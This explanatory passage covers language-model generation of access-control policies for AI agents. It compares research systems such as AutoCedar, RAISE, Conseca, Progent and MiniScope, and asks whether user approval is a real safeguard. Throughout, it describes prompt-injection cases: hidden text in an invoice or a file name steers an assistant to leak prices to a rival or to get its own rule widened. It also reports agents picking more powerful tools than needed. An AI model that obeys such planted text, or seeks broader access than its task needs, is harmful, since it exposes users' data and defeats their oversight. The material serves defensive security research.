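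Rego is more flexible because it allows more elaborate searches and lets policy authors define how rules combine, but it has no built-in meaning for "allow" or "deny". It builds on Datalog, the logic language that Biscuit tokens also use. No program can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent, so Cutler and colleagues think a full analysis tool for Rego would be difficult to build. A company can still test its Rego policies on sample requests, and simple policies may be easy to compare.

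XACML handles conditions on many kinds of attributes, including numbers and the time of day. It also lets the policy author choose how to resolve conflicts between rules, so a translator that picks the wrong method could let a permission override Maya's exception. The XACML analysis tools that Cutler and colleagues describe cover only parts of the language.

In NGAC, one connection would let the assistant read and write in projectAlpha, and a prohibition would block it from financials2023. *A Comparison of Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Standards* (Ferraiolo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2016) finds that NGAC can restrict a program separately from its user, which XACML can't. NGAC can also base decisions on past events, for example by blocking someone who has read one set of data from reading another. However, it doesn't take account of circumstances such as the time of day. When Habib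 and colleagues exported policies to NIST's reference software for NGAC, they had to keep conditions as comments, which the software doesn't enforce. They also tested a stricter export that leaves out any permission with a condition, which prevents the software from granting too much access but blocks some legitimate requests.

These comparisons come partly from people with an interest in the outcome. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar, and they call parts of their comparison subjective. Ferraiolo disclosed that he belonged to the NGAC working group. His comparison is also ten years old.

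NGAC's most useful feature for Maya may be that it can efficiently list everything the assistant can open. She might not notice a missing case in a policy, but she could recognise budget-draft in a list of files. Her company could produce a similar list with Cedar by testing each file in turn. In Cutler and colleagues' test of a file-sharing system, a typical decision took about five millionths of a second, so checking several thousand project files would take well under a second.

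## How accurately language models write access rules

Researchers score generated policies in three main ways. Validity is the easiest to measure. A validator checks that the policy follows the policy language's grammar and uses only names and types defined in the system. Researchers can also run test requests against the policy and compare the results with the expected ones. The strictest measure is equivalence, which requires the policy to produce the same result as a reference policy for every possible request.

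Suppose Maya's company lets the invoice agent approve an invoice if it matches an order or is under $50, but never if the invoice is in dispute. A model might write this rule:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"approve",
  resource is Invoice
)
when {
  resource.matchesOrder ||
  resource.amount < 50 && !resource.disputed
};
```

The rule is valid, but Cedar applies "&&" (and) before "||" (or), so the condition about disputes limits only the invoices under $50.

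| Invoice | Intended answer | The rule's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $200, matches an order, no dispute | permit | permit |
| $30, no order, no dispute | permit | permit |
| $30, no order, disputed | deny | deny |
| $200, no order, no dispute | deny | deny |
| $200, matches an order, disputed | deny | permit |

A tester who left out the last invoice would find no error, and the agent could approve a bill that the company is contesting.

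A symbolic solver can find an invoice that the generated policy permits and the reference policy denies, even if nobody thinks to test that case. It treats each property of the invoice as an unknown and searches for values that produce this disagreement. The two policies always agree on undisputed invoices, so the invoice must be disputed. The reference policy denies all disputed invoices, while the generated policy permits only those that match an order. The solver returns a complete example, such as a disputed $200 invoice with a matching order.

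It then searches for a request that the reference permits and the generated policy denies. Here it finds none, which proves that the rule never blocks an approval the company wanted. Two policies are equivalent only if both searches find nothing. With 20 yes-or-no conditions, a tester would have to check more than a million combinations, but a solver can rule out large groups of them at once. The method needs a reference policy, which researchers can write for an experiment but Maya doesn't have.

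Researchers tried to extract access rules from text before today's language models existed. According to Habib and colleagues, Text2Policy, a 2012 system, found access rules in software documents with 86.3% accuracy. Later systems used grammatical patterns and then neural networks, but mostly produced simple statements of who may do what to which resource. In 2024, a team using GPT-4 reported a score of 99% on text written by a language model. When Habib and colleagues ran that method on four public datasets, its output exactly matched a human annotator's for only 3.7% to 18.7% of sentences.

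### AutoCedar

Vatsa and colleagues first posted AutoCedar in July 2026. Before a model writes a policy, AutoCedar creates something to check the policy against. It would handle the invoice rule roughly as follows.

1. Software splits the requirements into sentences and tags each one, so that a reviewer can trace every later part to its source.
2. If the application has no schema, a language model proposes the vocabulary one item at a time, such as "an invoice has an amount". A reviewer accepts or rejects each item.
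3. The model maps sentences to requests. It should find two ways for an invoice to qualify (a matching order or a small amount) and a restriction on disputes that applies to both. The reviewer checks this map.
4. The model writes a short Cedar rule for each condition. Software confirms that the rule permits some requests but not all, and never causes an error. The reviewer then compares a plain-English version with the original sentence.
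5. Software combines the approved rules into a floor and a ceiling, the bounds on what the policy must and may permit. Both would contain undisputed invoices that match an order or are under $50.
6. The model writes the whole policy, and a verifier, which includes Cedar's solver, checks it against the bounds. If the policy fails, AutoCedar tells the model to tighten or loosen it and usually gives an example of a wrong decision. After 20 failed attempts, by default, it returns no policy.

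The faulty rule would exceed the ceiling, so AutoCedar would show the model the disputed $200 invoice and tell it to tighten the policy. In a run on requirements for conference software, the model's first policy stopped a reviewer from reading a review they had submitted. After being told to loosen the policy, the model passed all 79 checks on its second attempt.

Suppose instead that the model applied the dispute restriction only to small invoices in step 3, and the reviewer approved this. The floor would then include disputed invoices that match an order, and the verifier would require the faulty rule. Vatsa and colleagues point out that joining the floors AutoCedar calculates already produces a policy that satisfies its bounds. Step 6 therefore can't correct a misreading, and the result's accuracy depends mainly on steps 2 to 4.

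In the main test, AutoCedar and direct generation used the same model, GPT-6-Luna, to translate 200 requirements from 43 kinds of application. Both received the correct schema. AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the reference in 178 cases (89.0%), compared with 132 (66.0%) for direct generation.

Three of AutoCedar's 22 failures were runs that didn't finish. In the other 19, the policy passed every check but the bounds were wrong. In 17 of these, the floor required the policy to permit requests that the reference denied. In three, the ceiling excluded requests that the reference permitted. One case had both errors and is included in both counts.

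Another test used requirements for a course-registration system, conference software called CyberChair, and iTrust, a health-care application. This time each method had to create its own schema. Vatsa and colleagues derived 316 requests from rules that another research team had annotated:

| | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the schema could express | 270 | 253 |
| Of those, correct decisions | 268 | 109 |

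Most of the difference came from the policy that direct generation wrote for iTrust, which used generic resources and broad actions and decided only 51 of 189 requests correctly. Direct generation's policies for the other two applications were right on 58 of 64. Each method wrote one policy per application, so the 316 requests tested only three policies per method.

Models seem to satisfy bounds easily when someone else supplies them. On CedarBench, a set of 221 tasks that come with a schema and bounds, AutoCedar succeeded every time with both GPT-5.5 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, and needed fewer than three attempts on average.

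Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested AutoCedar with human reviewers in steps 2 to 4, where a language model can also do the reviewing. They did ask 14 people to compare finished policies on particular requests, and the participants preferred AutoCedar's policies in 82 of 98 answers.

### RAISE

AutoCedar calls a model several times for each policy. Zhou and colleagues instead trained smaller models to write a correct policy in one attempt, using a method called RAISE. They created 5,800 fictional requirements in 44 areas, such as invoice approval. For each requirement, they used AutoCedar to produce a schema, a set of checks and a policy that passed the checks.

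The models were versions of Qwen with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. They first learned from 4,386 requirements paired with finished policies, and then practised on 1,039 more. For each practice requirement, a model wrote eight policies, and the training rewarded those that passed every check. If all eight failed, RAISE chose up to four of the most frequently failed checks and let the model try again with hints. Each hint described one failed check and, where possible, gave a request that the earlier policies had decided wrongly. The training corrected for the hints so that the finished model could work without them.

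Zhou and colleagues tested the models on 375 further requirements:

| Model | Valid policies | Policies passing every check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen 9B, untrained | 45.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen 9B, after learning from examples | 99.2% | 42.9% |
| Qwen 9B, after practice with hints | 99.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 27B, untrained | 79.7% | 28.8% |
| Qwen 27B, after learning from examples | 99.7% | 46.4% |
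| Qwen 27B, after practice with hints | 99.7% | 48.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the finished examples. With practice, the smaller model solved 15 more requirements and the larger one solved six more. Each result comes from a single training run, so the gain of six could be partly chance.

Feedback at the time of use helped much more. When Zhou and colleagues told the 9B model which checks its policy had failed and gave it examples, its score rose from 42.9% to 64.0% after one revision. When they told it only that the policy was wrong, it reached 45.3%. But the feedback came from the same checks that determined the score, so it revealed part of the answer key. A company could give this feedback only if it had already worked out what its policy should permit.

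In another experiment, all the requirements came from one fictional organisation with a fixed schema and six actions. The 9B model solved 7.8% of 256 test cases before training on that organisation and 94.9% after training on 1,024 of its cases. This may be the most useful result for a large company, because its rules are likely to follow similar patterns. However, few companies have a thousand requirements with verified answers to train on.

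### Policies scored on test requests

*Prose2Policy (P2P)*, by Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy of Apple (2026), describes a pipeline that translates sentences into Rego. A language model extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose from each sentence. It then uses these parts to write a policy, which the pipeline compiles and tests.

The pipeline was tested on 485 sentences from ACRE, a dataset of access-control statements. It accepted 389 of them and produced 371 policies that compiled. Of these, 82.2% passed a test of access they should permit, and 98.9% passed a test of access they should refuse. The second figure is weak evidence of accuracy on its own, because policies that refused everything would score 100% on that test.

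The pipeline also wrote the tests, using the same extracted parts. If it misread "the assigned nurse" as any nurse, the policy and its tests would contain the same mistake. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognise this problem and plan to generate the tests separately.

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) compare a more elaborate version of the pipeline with a single prompt, using Claude for both. The pipeline gives the model a list of valid names and sends back errors for up to three rounds of correction. It also checks for missing conditions about ownership or status, such as "their own records" or "pending".

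A policy counts as correct if it compiles and passes a style check and both kinds of test. By this measure, the pipeline succeeded on 50.3% of 372 ACRE sentences and the single prompt on 15.3%. Much of the gap arose because the single prompt produced no policy for 295 sentences. On the 77 sentences where both methods produced a policy, the pipeline succeeded on 90.9% and the single prompt on 74.0%.

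The pipeline also adjusts its tests to fit the policy. It adds any details a request needs to satisfy the generated rule, so a rule with an unwanted extra condition can still pass. If a test requires the rule to refuse a request but the rule permits it, the pipeline changes the request so that the rule refuses it. This repairs badly written tests, but it can also hide a rule that is too broad. The 50.3% is therefore a better measure of how often the pipeline produces a working policy than of how often that policy matches the meaning of the original sentence.

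*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which nobody has written the requirements down in one place. The system gathers evidence from an application's code, comments and documentation, writes a policy, and uses the validator's error messages to repair it. For example, the documentation of one online bookstore says that publishers may view their own books. The code shows that a book's "owner" is its publisher, and a comment describes an exception, missing from the documentation, that gives one publisher access to another's book.

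Mostofa and colleagues tested Reparo on 228 public software projects that use Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA, a language that bases access on relationships such as membership. Between 40.6% and 55.7% of the developers' own policies failed validation, depending on the language, so they were unsuitable as references. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the policies instead, and GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 used the same evidence to write test requests with expected answers.

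After repair, at least 99% of the generated policies in each language were valid. Their answers matched the expected ones in 98.2% to 99.6% of tests for OpenFGA, 82.0% to 86.5% for Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% for Rego. A manual review of 390 sampled tests found 91.5% to 96.9% of them correct.

Using different models for the policy and the tests reduces the chance that both make the same mistake, but they can still misread the evidence in the same way. Reparo also rechecks a test when the policy disagrees with it, and corrects the expected answer if the evidence supports the policy. It checks tests less closely when the two agree, so a shared mistake is likely to survive.

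### Translating rules back into English

In the system that Habib and colleagues built for NIST's Next Generation Access Control, the language model only fills in a fixed form for each sentence, stating who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. A grammar prevents it from writing anything outside the form. Ordinary software then turns the completed forms into a policy.

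The system next translates each rule back into English and uses a separate call to a language model to check whether the translation means the same as the original sentence. For the faulty invoice rule, the translation might read: "The agent may approve any invoice that matches an order, and any undisputed invoice under $50." A reader who doesn't know Cedar could see that this lets the agent approve a disputed invoice if it matches an order.

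Habib and colleagues tested the system on 714 sentences from four datasets and judged 95.7% of its translations faithful, compared with 83.9% to 90.3% for the other methods they tested. They judged the outputs in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. Exact agreement with an annotator's rules was lower, at 30% to 64% depending on the dataset, because a sentence often has more than one correct translation.

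The English check sent 10.5% of sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 mistakes. A reviewer would reread about 75 sentences, about a third of which would contain a mistake. For comparison, the structural tests in the team's earlier system caught 9.2% of a set of deliberate errors of meaning. The new system runs on a local server with openly available models, so a company can keep its rules on its premises.

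### Why the scores can't be ranked

The six systems use different material and different definitions of success:

| System | Material | What counts as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCedar | 200 generated requirements | Same answer as the reference policy to every request | 89.0% |
| RAISE | 375 generated requirements | Passing every check produced by AutoCedar | 46.9% and 48.0% |
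| Structured Decomposition | 372 sentences | Compiling, and passing a style check and the pipeline's tests | 50.3% |
| Prose2Policy | 371 compiled policies | Passing tests of access to permit, and of access to refuse | 82.2% and 98.9% |
| Reparo | 228 software projects | Agreement with test answers from another model | 76.3% to 99.6% |
| Habib and colleagues' system | 714 sentences | Researchers' judgement that the rules match the sentence | 95.7% |

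Scores for single sentences look higher than scores for whole policies partly because a policy is correct only if every sentence in it is translated correctly. If a system translates each sentence correctly 95.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all the sentences of a 20-sentence policy right only about 42% of the time.

Even AutoCedar and RAISE, which come from overlapping teams and both use Cedar, are hard to compare. GPT-6-Luna working alone matched 66.0% of AutoCedar's references, while GPT-6 Astra passed all of RAISE's checks only 33.6% of the time. The two papers used different requirements and different sources for the answers used in scoring. AutoCedar produced RAISE's checks, and in AutoCedar's own 200-case test, 19 of the 197 completed sets of bounds ruled out the reference policy.

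If a similar share of RAISE's checks are wrong, a model that interprets the corresponding requirements correctly will fail those checks, and a model trained on them may learn the wrong interpretation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models may partly have learned how AutoCedar interprets ambiguous text. An error rate of about 10% wouldn't explain why leading models fail two-thirds of the time, but it would make the trained models' lead harder to interpret.

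AutoCedar's 200 references are stronger evidence. Vatsa and colleagues designed the rules, but ordinary software compiled them into policies without using either method's output. However, a language model wrote the requirements from complete specifications, and Vatsa and colleagues concede that the text is more explicit than real requirements documents.

RAISE's requirements are also more detailed than what a user tells an agent. Under one of them, finance managers may pay only approved invoices unless they are on the company network. The requirement specifies what is allowed on and off the network, for approved and unapproved invoices, and inside and outside business hours. Maya's instruction about projectAlpha was a single sentence that didn't define "financial".

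The sentences in ACRE and in Habib and colleagues' datasets are closer in length, but they come from documents about software and organisations. None of the six evaluations used instructions that people had given to their own agents. A short instruction might be easier to translate because it has fewer conditions, or harder because it leaves out more detail. The results suggest that models handle a single clear permission well but have more trouble when several conditions and exceptions interact.

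### Errors that grant too much access

Where researchers report the direction of errors, most errors grant too much access. Of AutoCedar's 19 wrong policies, 17 did so. In RAISE's tests, GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excessive access and 20.3% of those for missing access, while Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6% and 12.4%. Training reduced excessive access, but the Qwen models still failed more of the checks for it than of those for missing access.

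A likely reason is that omissions usually widen access. If a model leaves a condition out of a "permit" rule, the rule covers more requests. To make a rule too narrow, the model generally has to add a condition or leave out a whole permission.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found several omissions of this kind when they gave Claude a single prompt. Claude left out the ownership condition in three of the five policies that needed one, and the status condition in four of nine. In five of the eight policies that should have prohibited something, it didn't write a correct prohibition, and often relied on the default answer of "deny". Relying on the default does no harm unless another rule permits the request, as Maya's rule for projectAlpha would permit a request for financials2023. There were too few policies to estimate how often these errors happen.

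Prose2Policy's results seem to show the opposite, because its policies failed more tests of access they should permit than of access they should deny. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of those failures to faulty tests. Systems that reject unclear sentences can also leave a user with too little access, because they write no rule for those sentences.

### A commercial rule writer

Amazon's service for running AI agents, Bedrock AgentCore, can write access rules. According to Vatsa and colleagues, its policy feature translates plain language into Cedar and analyses the result with Cedar's own tools. They say it checks for general faults, such as invalid or conflicting rules, but doesn't compare the policy with reviewed bounds for each requirement. They didn't test it against AutoCedar.

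These general checks are useful, but the faulty invoice rule would probably pass them. It is valid, permits some invoices and refuses others, and does not conflict with any other rule. To find the error, Amazon's tool would need to be given the company's requirement that the agent never approve a disputed invoice.

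## Rules made for a single task, and who approves them

The rule about disputed invoices is a standing policy. Maya's company approves it once, and the policy engine applies it until someone changes it. A system can instead write a rule for a single request and discard it when the job ends. Software has to write these rules, because drafting one by hand before every email would be too slow.

Suppose Maya tells the assistant: "Send the supplier last month's invoice total." A temporary rule for this request might be:

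```
allow read_file   when path == "/projectAlpha/invoices/2026-09.pdf"
allow send_email  when to == "accounts@supplier.example"
                  and attachments.length == 0
```

The address comes from the company's supplier register, not from the invoice, which the supplier wrote. The engine blocks any call that neither rule allows, so the assistant can't open financials2023 or attach a file. The engine doesn't check the email's text, so the assistant could still get the total wrong.

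A standing rule would have to cover this request and every similar one that Maya might make later:

| | Temporary rule | Standing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Files the assistant may read | One invoice | Every supplier's invoices, for any month |
| Emails it may send | To this supplier, without attachments | To any supplier, with attachments for the jobs that need them |
| When the permission ends | When the job is finished | When someone removes it |

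Suppose hidden text in the invoice tells the assistant to send other suppliers' prices to a rival firm that also supplies Maya's company. The standing rule permits the assistant to read the other invoices and email the rival, while the temporary rule permits neither step.

Companies usually give agents the broader kind of access. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent typically starts with a fixed set of credentials covering every tool its role might need. Ordinary applications have this problem too, even though their jobs are much more predictable. *OAuthHub* (2026) reports that Canvas, a learning platform, requests full access to a user's Google Drive, but only reads files so that students can choose one to submit. Canvas requests too much partly because none of Google's scopes is narrow enough.

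### Why standing rules go out of date

A standing rule can become wrong when someone adds a folder or moves a file, as happened with financials2024, or when the purpose of a request changes. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) give the example of deleting emails, which may be right when a user wants to clear out junk but wrong during most other jobs. A fixed rule has to allow deletion or forbid it, so it will be too loose for some jobs or too strict for others. Tsai and Bagdasarian argue that the problem grows with the range of jobs an agent can do, because nobody can foresee all of them.

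People also tend to fix standing rules by widening them. If the supplier changes its address, the old rule blocks Maya's email. An administrator could update the address, but allowing email to anyone is easier and keeps the problem from recurring.

A permission can also remain in force after the agent has finished using it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each action correctly from keeping authority to a minimum for as long as it lasts. Once the assistant has read the invoice total, it no longer needs access to the invoice. If it then reads a malicious email, the attacker can use any access it still has. Rashidi describes a system, PORTICO, that withdraws an agent's permission as soon as the relevant subtask ends, which would help with both temporary and standing rules.

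It isn't safe to give an agent broad access and expect it to use only what it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases.

### Conseca: a rule written from trusted information

Tsai and Bagdasarian, who work at Google, call their system Conseca. It would handle Maya's request as follows.

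1. The software collects the information that the assistant's developer has marked as trusted.
2. A language model reads Maya's request, the trusted information and the documentation for the available tools. It writes limits for each tool and a short reason for each limit.
3. Ordinary software checks every action the assistant proposes. If it refuses one, it returns the reason, and the assistant can try another way.

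In the prototype, the trusted information includes the user's name, the date, known email addresses, and the names of files and folders. The model that writes the rule never receives the contents of a file or an email, so an instruction inside an invoice can't change the rule, though it may still mislead the assistant.

File names, like folder names, can contain hidden instructions, and suppliers often name their own invoice files. Tsai and Bagdasarian recognise a similar risk with email addresses, which can be long enough to contain an instruction. They suggest that a developer might trust only addresses from a domain that the company monitors.

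### Progent: a rule that changes during the job

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the rule change as the assistant learns more. A language model writes the first version from the user's request and the list of tools. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose a new version, and a solver compares it with the old one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ is a narrowing when:

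```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow the policy. Any other change allows at least one call that the old policy didn't, so it counts as an expansion and needs approval. Replacing one permitted address with another is therefore an expansion, even though the number of addresses stays the same.

Suppose the first rule for Maya's request allows the assistant to look up the supplier, read the invoices folder and send email to any address. The supplier register returns accounts@supplier.example, and the rule-writing model proposes limiting email to that address. This narrows the rule, so it takes effect at once. The assistant then opens the invoice, which contains a hidden instruction to send a copy to another address. If the instruction deceives the rule-writing model too, the model may propose adding that address. The solver identifies this change as an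 expansion, so Progent requires approval.

If the assistant had opened the invoice first, while the rule still allowed email to any address, the deceived model could have limited email to the attacker's address. Progent would have applied that change automatically because it narrowed the rule. Progent guarantees that the set of permitted calls never grows without approval, but a broad first rule can still permit harmful calls.

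Shi and colleagues reduce the exposure to hostile text by splitting each update into two steps. The model first decides whether an update is needed without seeing the tool's result, and reads the result only if it decides to update. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a hostile result could still lead Progent's update step to loosen the rules. The solver prevents this from happening unnoticed, but the warning applies in full if the user approves every expansion.

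### MiniScope: permissions calculated from the service's own scopes

In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the assistant submits a plan listing its intended calls, and software rather than a language model calculates the smallest set of OAuth scopes that permits them. The software uses the service's public documentation, which lists the calls each scope covers.

The calculation is needed because several scopes may permit the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of 37 calls. Suppose an email service has one scope for reading, which permits 20 kinds of call, one for sending, which permits five, and one for full access, which permits 50. To find the supplier's last message and reply to it, the assistant could use the first two scopes or full access alone. MiniScope gives each scope v a cost, here the number of calls it permits, and sets x(v) to 1 if it selects the scope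 and 0 otherwise:

```
minimise     Σ cost(v) · x(v)
subject to   at least one selected scope permits each planned call
```

Reading and sending have a combined weight of 25, lower than the 50 for full access, so MiniScope selects them. It then prompts Maya to approve any scope she hasn't already granted. After that, a credential broker checks each call and adds her real credentials.

Counting calls is a rough measure of risk, because a call that deletes a mailbox counts the same as one that reads a setting. Zhu and colleagues also found that Google Calendar's general scope for reading events permits fewer kinds of call than the one limited to calendars the user owns. The general scope is therefore narrower by their measure, even though it can expose more calendars.

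There may also be no single smallest permission. Suppose one scope lets the assistant read and label messages, and another lets it read messages and write drafts. Either is enough for reading, but neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope settles such choices through its cost model and doesn't discuss whether the result is unique. Maya might rather let the assistant label messages than write drafts, but the number of calls doesn't reflect that preference.

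The three designs would treat Maya's request differently:

| | Conseca | Progent | MiniScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces the rule | A language model | A language model, with a solver to check changes | A solver |
| What it works from | The request, trusted information and tool documentation | The request and tool list, then tool results | The assistant's plan and the list of scopes |
| Can it limit email to one supplier? | Yes | Yes | No, unless the service has such a scope |
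| What happens if the invoice leads the assistant to seek more access | The rule stays the same | An expansion needs approval | Maya must approve any new scope |

MiniScope is the least vulnerable to a model's mistakes in writing rules, but also the least precise. Once Maya lets the assistant send email, it can write to anyone. Zhu and colleagues suggest reading the recipient from the plan and allowing email only to that person, but they leave this as an optional extension because more detailed approvals could overwhelm users.

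### What the tests found

Only Progent's designers measured how often attacks succeeded:

| Test | Successful attacks, before and after | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Conseca, 20 office tasks | No rate reported | 14.0 and 12.0 of 20 |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% and 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% and 3.9% | Little change |
| Progent, AgentDojo, tested by a rival team | 45.6% and more than 5.1% | 81.4% and 68.0% |
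| MiniScope | No rate reported | No rate reported |

Tsai and Bagdasarian averaged their results over five trials. A fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion completed 12.2 tasks, about the same as Conseca. A fixed policy that prevented all changes completed none, because every task required a change. To test security, they planted an email asking for messages about urgent vulnerabilities to be forwarded. The unprotected agent forwarded messages even when the user had asked it only to sort emails. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This is a useful demonstration, but one planted email can't show how Conseca would perform against a range of attacks.

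Progent's figures are stronger evidence. In the main tests, GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the rules, and Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first rule alone reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%, and later updates reduced it to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks on the update process, including text that told the model to permit the attacker's tools, and reported only marginal increases in success.

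Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, who designed AgentCap, later ran Progent's released software on AgentDojo and found a much larger drop in task completion. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agent completed 68.0% of tasks under Progent, compared with 78.4% under AgentCap and about 81.4% with no protection. Under attack, it completed 59.6% with Progent and 74.9% with AgentCap. They say that Progent's rules often limited a tool to values the model had predicted, which blocked legitimate calls that used other values. They also report that fewer attacks succeeded with AgentCap, at 5.1%, than with Progent. Progent's rate must therefore have been above 5.1%, well above the 1.0% its designers measured.

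The two results aren't directly comparable. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that tried to make the agent prefer another legitimate hotel, arguing that tool rules can't prevent them. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao put them back. AgentCap also had an advantage, because its designers wrote its policies after reading descriptions of the test tasks, while Progent wrote a rule for each request as it came. Each figure in the later test comes from a single run. The comparison still casts doubt on the claim that Progent barely reduces the amount of work agents complete.

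MiniScope's tests compared its solver with language models that chose scopes for the same plans. The plans came from artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. On average, GPT-5's choices allowed 3% to 12% more kinds of call than the solver's, and Qwen 3's, an open model, allowed 28% to 119% more. Some of the models' choices were also too narrow to complete the plan. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time.

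Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to check real products. In 2025, the permissions that ChatGPT requested for its Gmail connection covered 50 kinds of call, although its listed functions needed only 32. The extra permissions included changing and deleting emails, although the connection was advertised as read-only. The researchers found six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connections they examined.

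These tests measure different things. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and recommends measuring wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. By that standard, important results are still missing for all three designs.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the rule-writer

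A rule protects Maya because the engine applies it even when an invoice has misled the assistant. That protection disappears if the same invoice can change the rule. An attacker could then use one piece of text to make the assistant seek the salary list and make the rule-writer permit it. Using a separate model to write the rule doesn't solve this if both models read the invoice.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same principle to programming. Its system, CapScope, sets an upper limit on authority for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available, and agents that join later can receive authority only within that limit.

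In *Authority Is Not a String*, the agent that delegates a subtask also proposes how much authority to pass on, so this limit matters if hostile text has already influenced that agent.

The drawback of this restriction is that the rule-writer must predict what the job will need. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. Without reading the email, the model can't determine whether the job involves booking a room or deleting a folder. It can allow so little that the job fails, or so much that the rule gives little protection.

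Even Maya's simple request can cause this difficulty. If the invoice file is called scan0041.pdf, the rule-writer can't tell that it is last month's, so it may have to allow access to the whole folder. If the supplier has emailed a new address, the rule will still contain the old one. That is inconvenient if the change is real, but it protects the company if the email came from a thief.

Software can sometimes pass on the missing facts safely. It could extract the date from each invoice and give the rule-writer only that date, in a fixed format. The date might still be false, but the format would leave no room for an instruction to the model, such as one to allow access to financials2023. When the missing fact is a sentence rather than a date or number, the system may have to ask Maya.

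The user's request may also contain untrusted text. Shi and colleagues assume that it doesn't, but Zhu and colleagues point out that users may paste in text from a web page or an email. If Maya pastes the supplier's message into her request, the rule-writer reads whatever the supplier wrote. To prevent this, the software would need to receive her own words separately from the pasted text and send only her words to the rule-writer.

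### Whether the user's approval makes a rule safe

User approval seems to solve the remaining problems. A model may write a bad rule, but the rule takes effect only if the user approves it, so a bad rule should do no harm. This argument depends on four premises:

1. The user reads the rule.
2. The user understands what it permits.
3. The user notices if it permits too much.
4. The user continues to do all this after many requests.

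Many users never see a rule. Zhu and colleagues describe four common arrangements: approval of every call, approval of risky calls only, a single approval when the user connects a service, and no approval at all. Under the last two, the user sees nothing when a particular job begins. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent systems, which found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval. Users who choose unrestricted access to avoid the requests no longer review anything.

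Even a careful reader can find a rule hard to understand. One of Conseca's published examples is a rule for replies to urgent work emails. According to its explanation, the recipient must be on the list of work contacts, but the rule only searches the address for "@work.com". It would therefore accept any address at that company, listed or not, as well as mallory@work.com.attacker.example, which belongs to a different domain. A user who read only the explanation would approve a broader rule than the one described. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler rule language for future versions, and rely on experts or further software to check that explanations match the rules.

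An error is even harder to notice when the rule leaves something out. The temporary rule for Maya's invoice total looks complete, but the only recipient field it restricts is "to". If the email tool also has a "cc" field, the assistant can copy the message to anyone. Maya would have to know how the tool works to see the gap. In other cases the rule contains a plausible mistake. Most of Progent's failures on Agent Security Bench involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions were very similar to those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell the two apart without knowing which tools to trust.

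In Progent's best result, successful attacks on AgentDojo fell to zero when a person checked the first rule and every expansion. This gives only limited support for human review, because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to just anyone and would reject a malicious address. They therefore assumed the second and third premises instead of testing them. Review also added little in that setting, since the generated rule accounted for most of the reduction and approving everything still kept successful attacks to 1.0%.

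The fourth premise depends partly on how often the system asks for confirmation. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, with about 500 requests to the agent. Between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. That is roughly 90 to 300 confirmations, or one to three a day, for a single service, and an assistant that used ten services could ask far more often. The simulated users were fixed strategies and a language model, which don't get tired, so the test measured how many prompts a person would receive but not whether they would read later prompts less carefully.

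Progent would probably request approval less often, since only 6% of its proposed updates on AgentDojo were expansions. If an assistant did 50 jobs a day with four updates each, Maya would get about 12 requests a day. Most would be legitimate. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, a user who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time and will rarely see a reason to be more careful. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are reading the requests. To find out, researchers would have to include some bad requests and count how many people reject them.

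This evidence doesn't support treating approval as a guarantee. None of the three projects measured how well ordinary users review generated rules. Approval is more likely to help when a request is rare, concerns something the user knows about, and describes its effect plainly, as in "Send the September total to an address that isn't in your supplier register?"

### Asking less often, or asking differently

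One remedy is to require approval only for risky actions. Zhu and colleagues write that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs low-risk actions automatically and asks for approval for others, such as network access. Progent lets users set different approval rules for each tool. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to keep requiring approval for actions such as unlocking a door, even if generated rules cover everything else.

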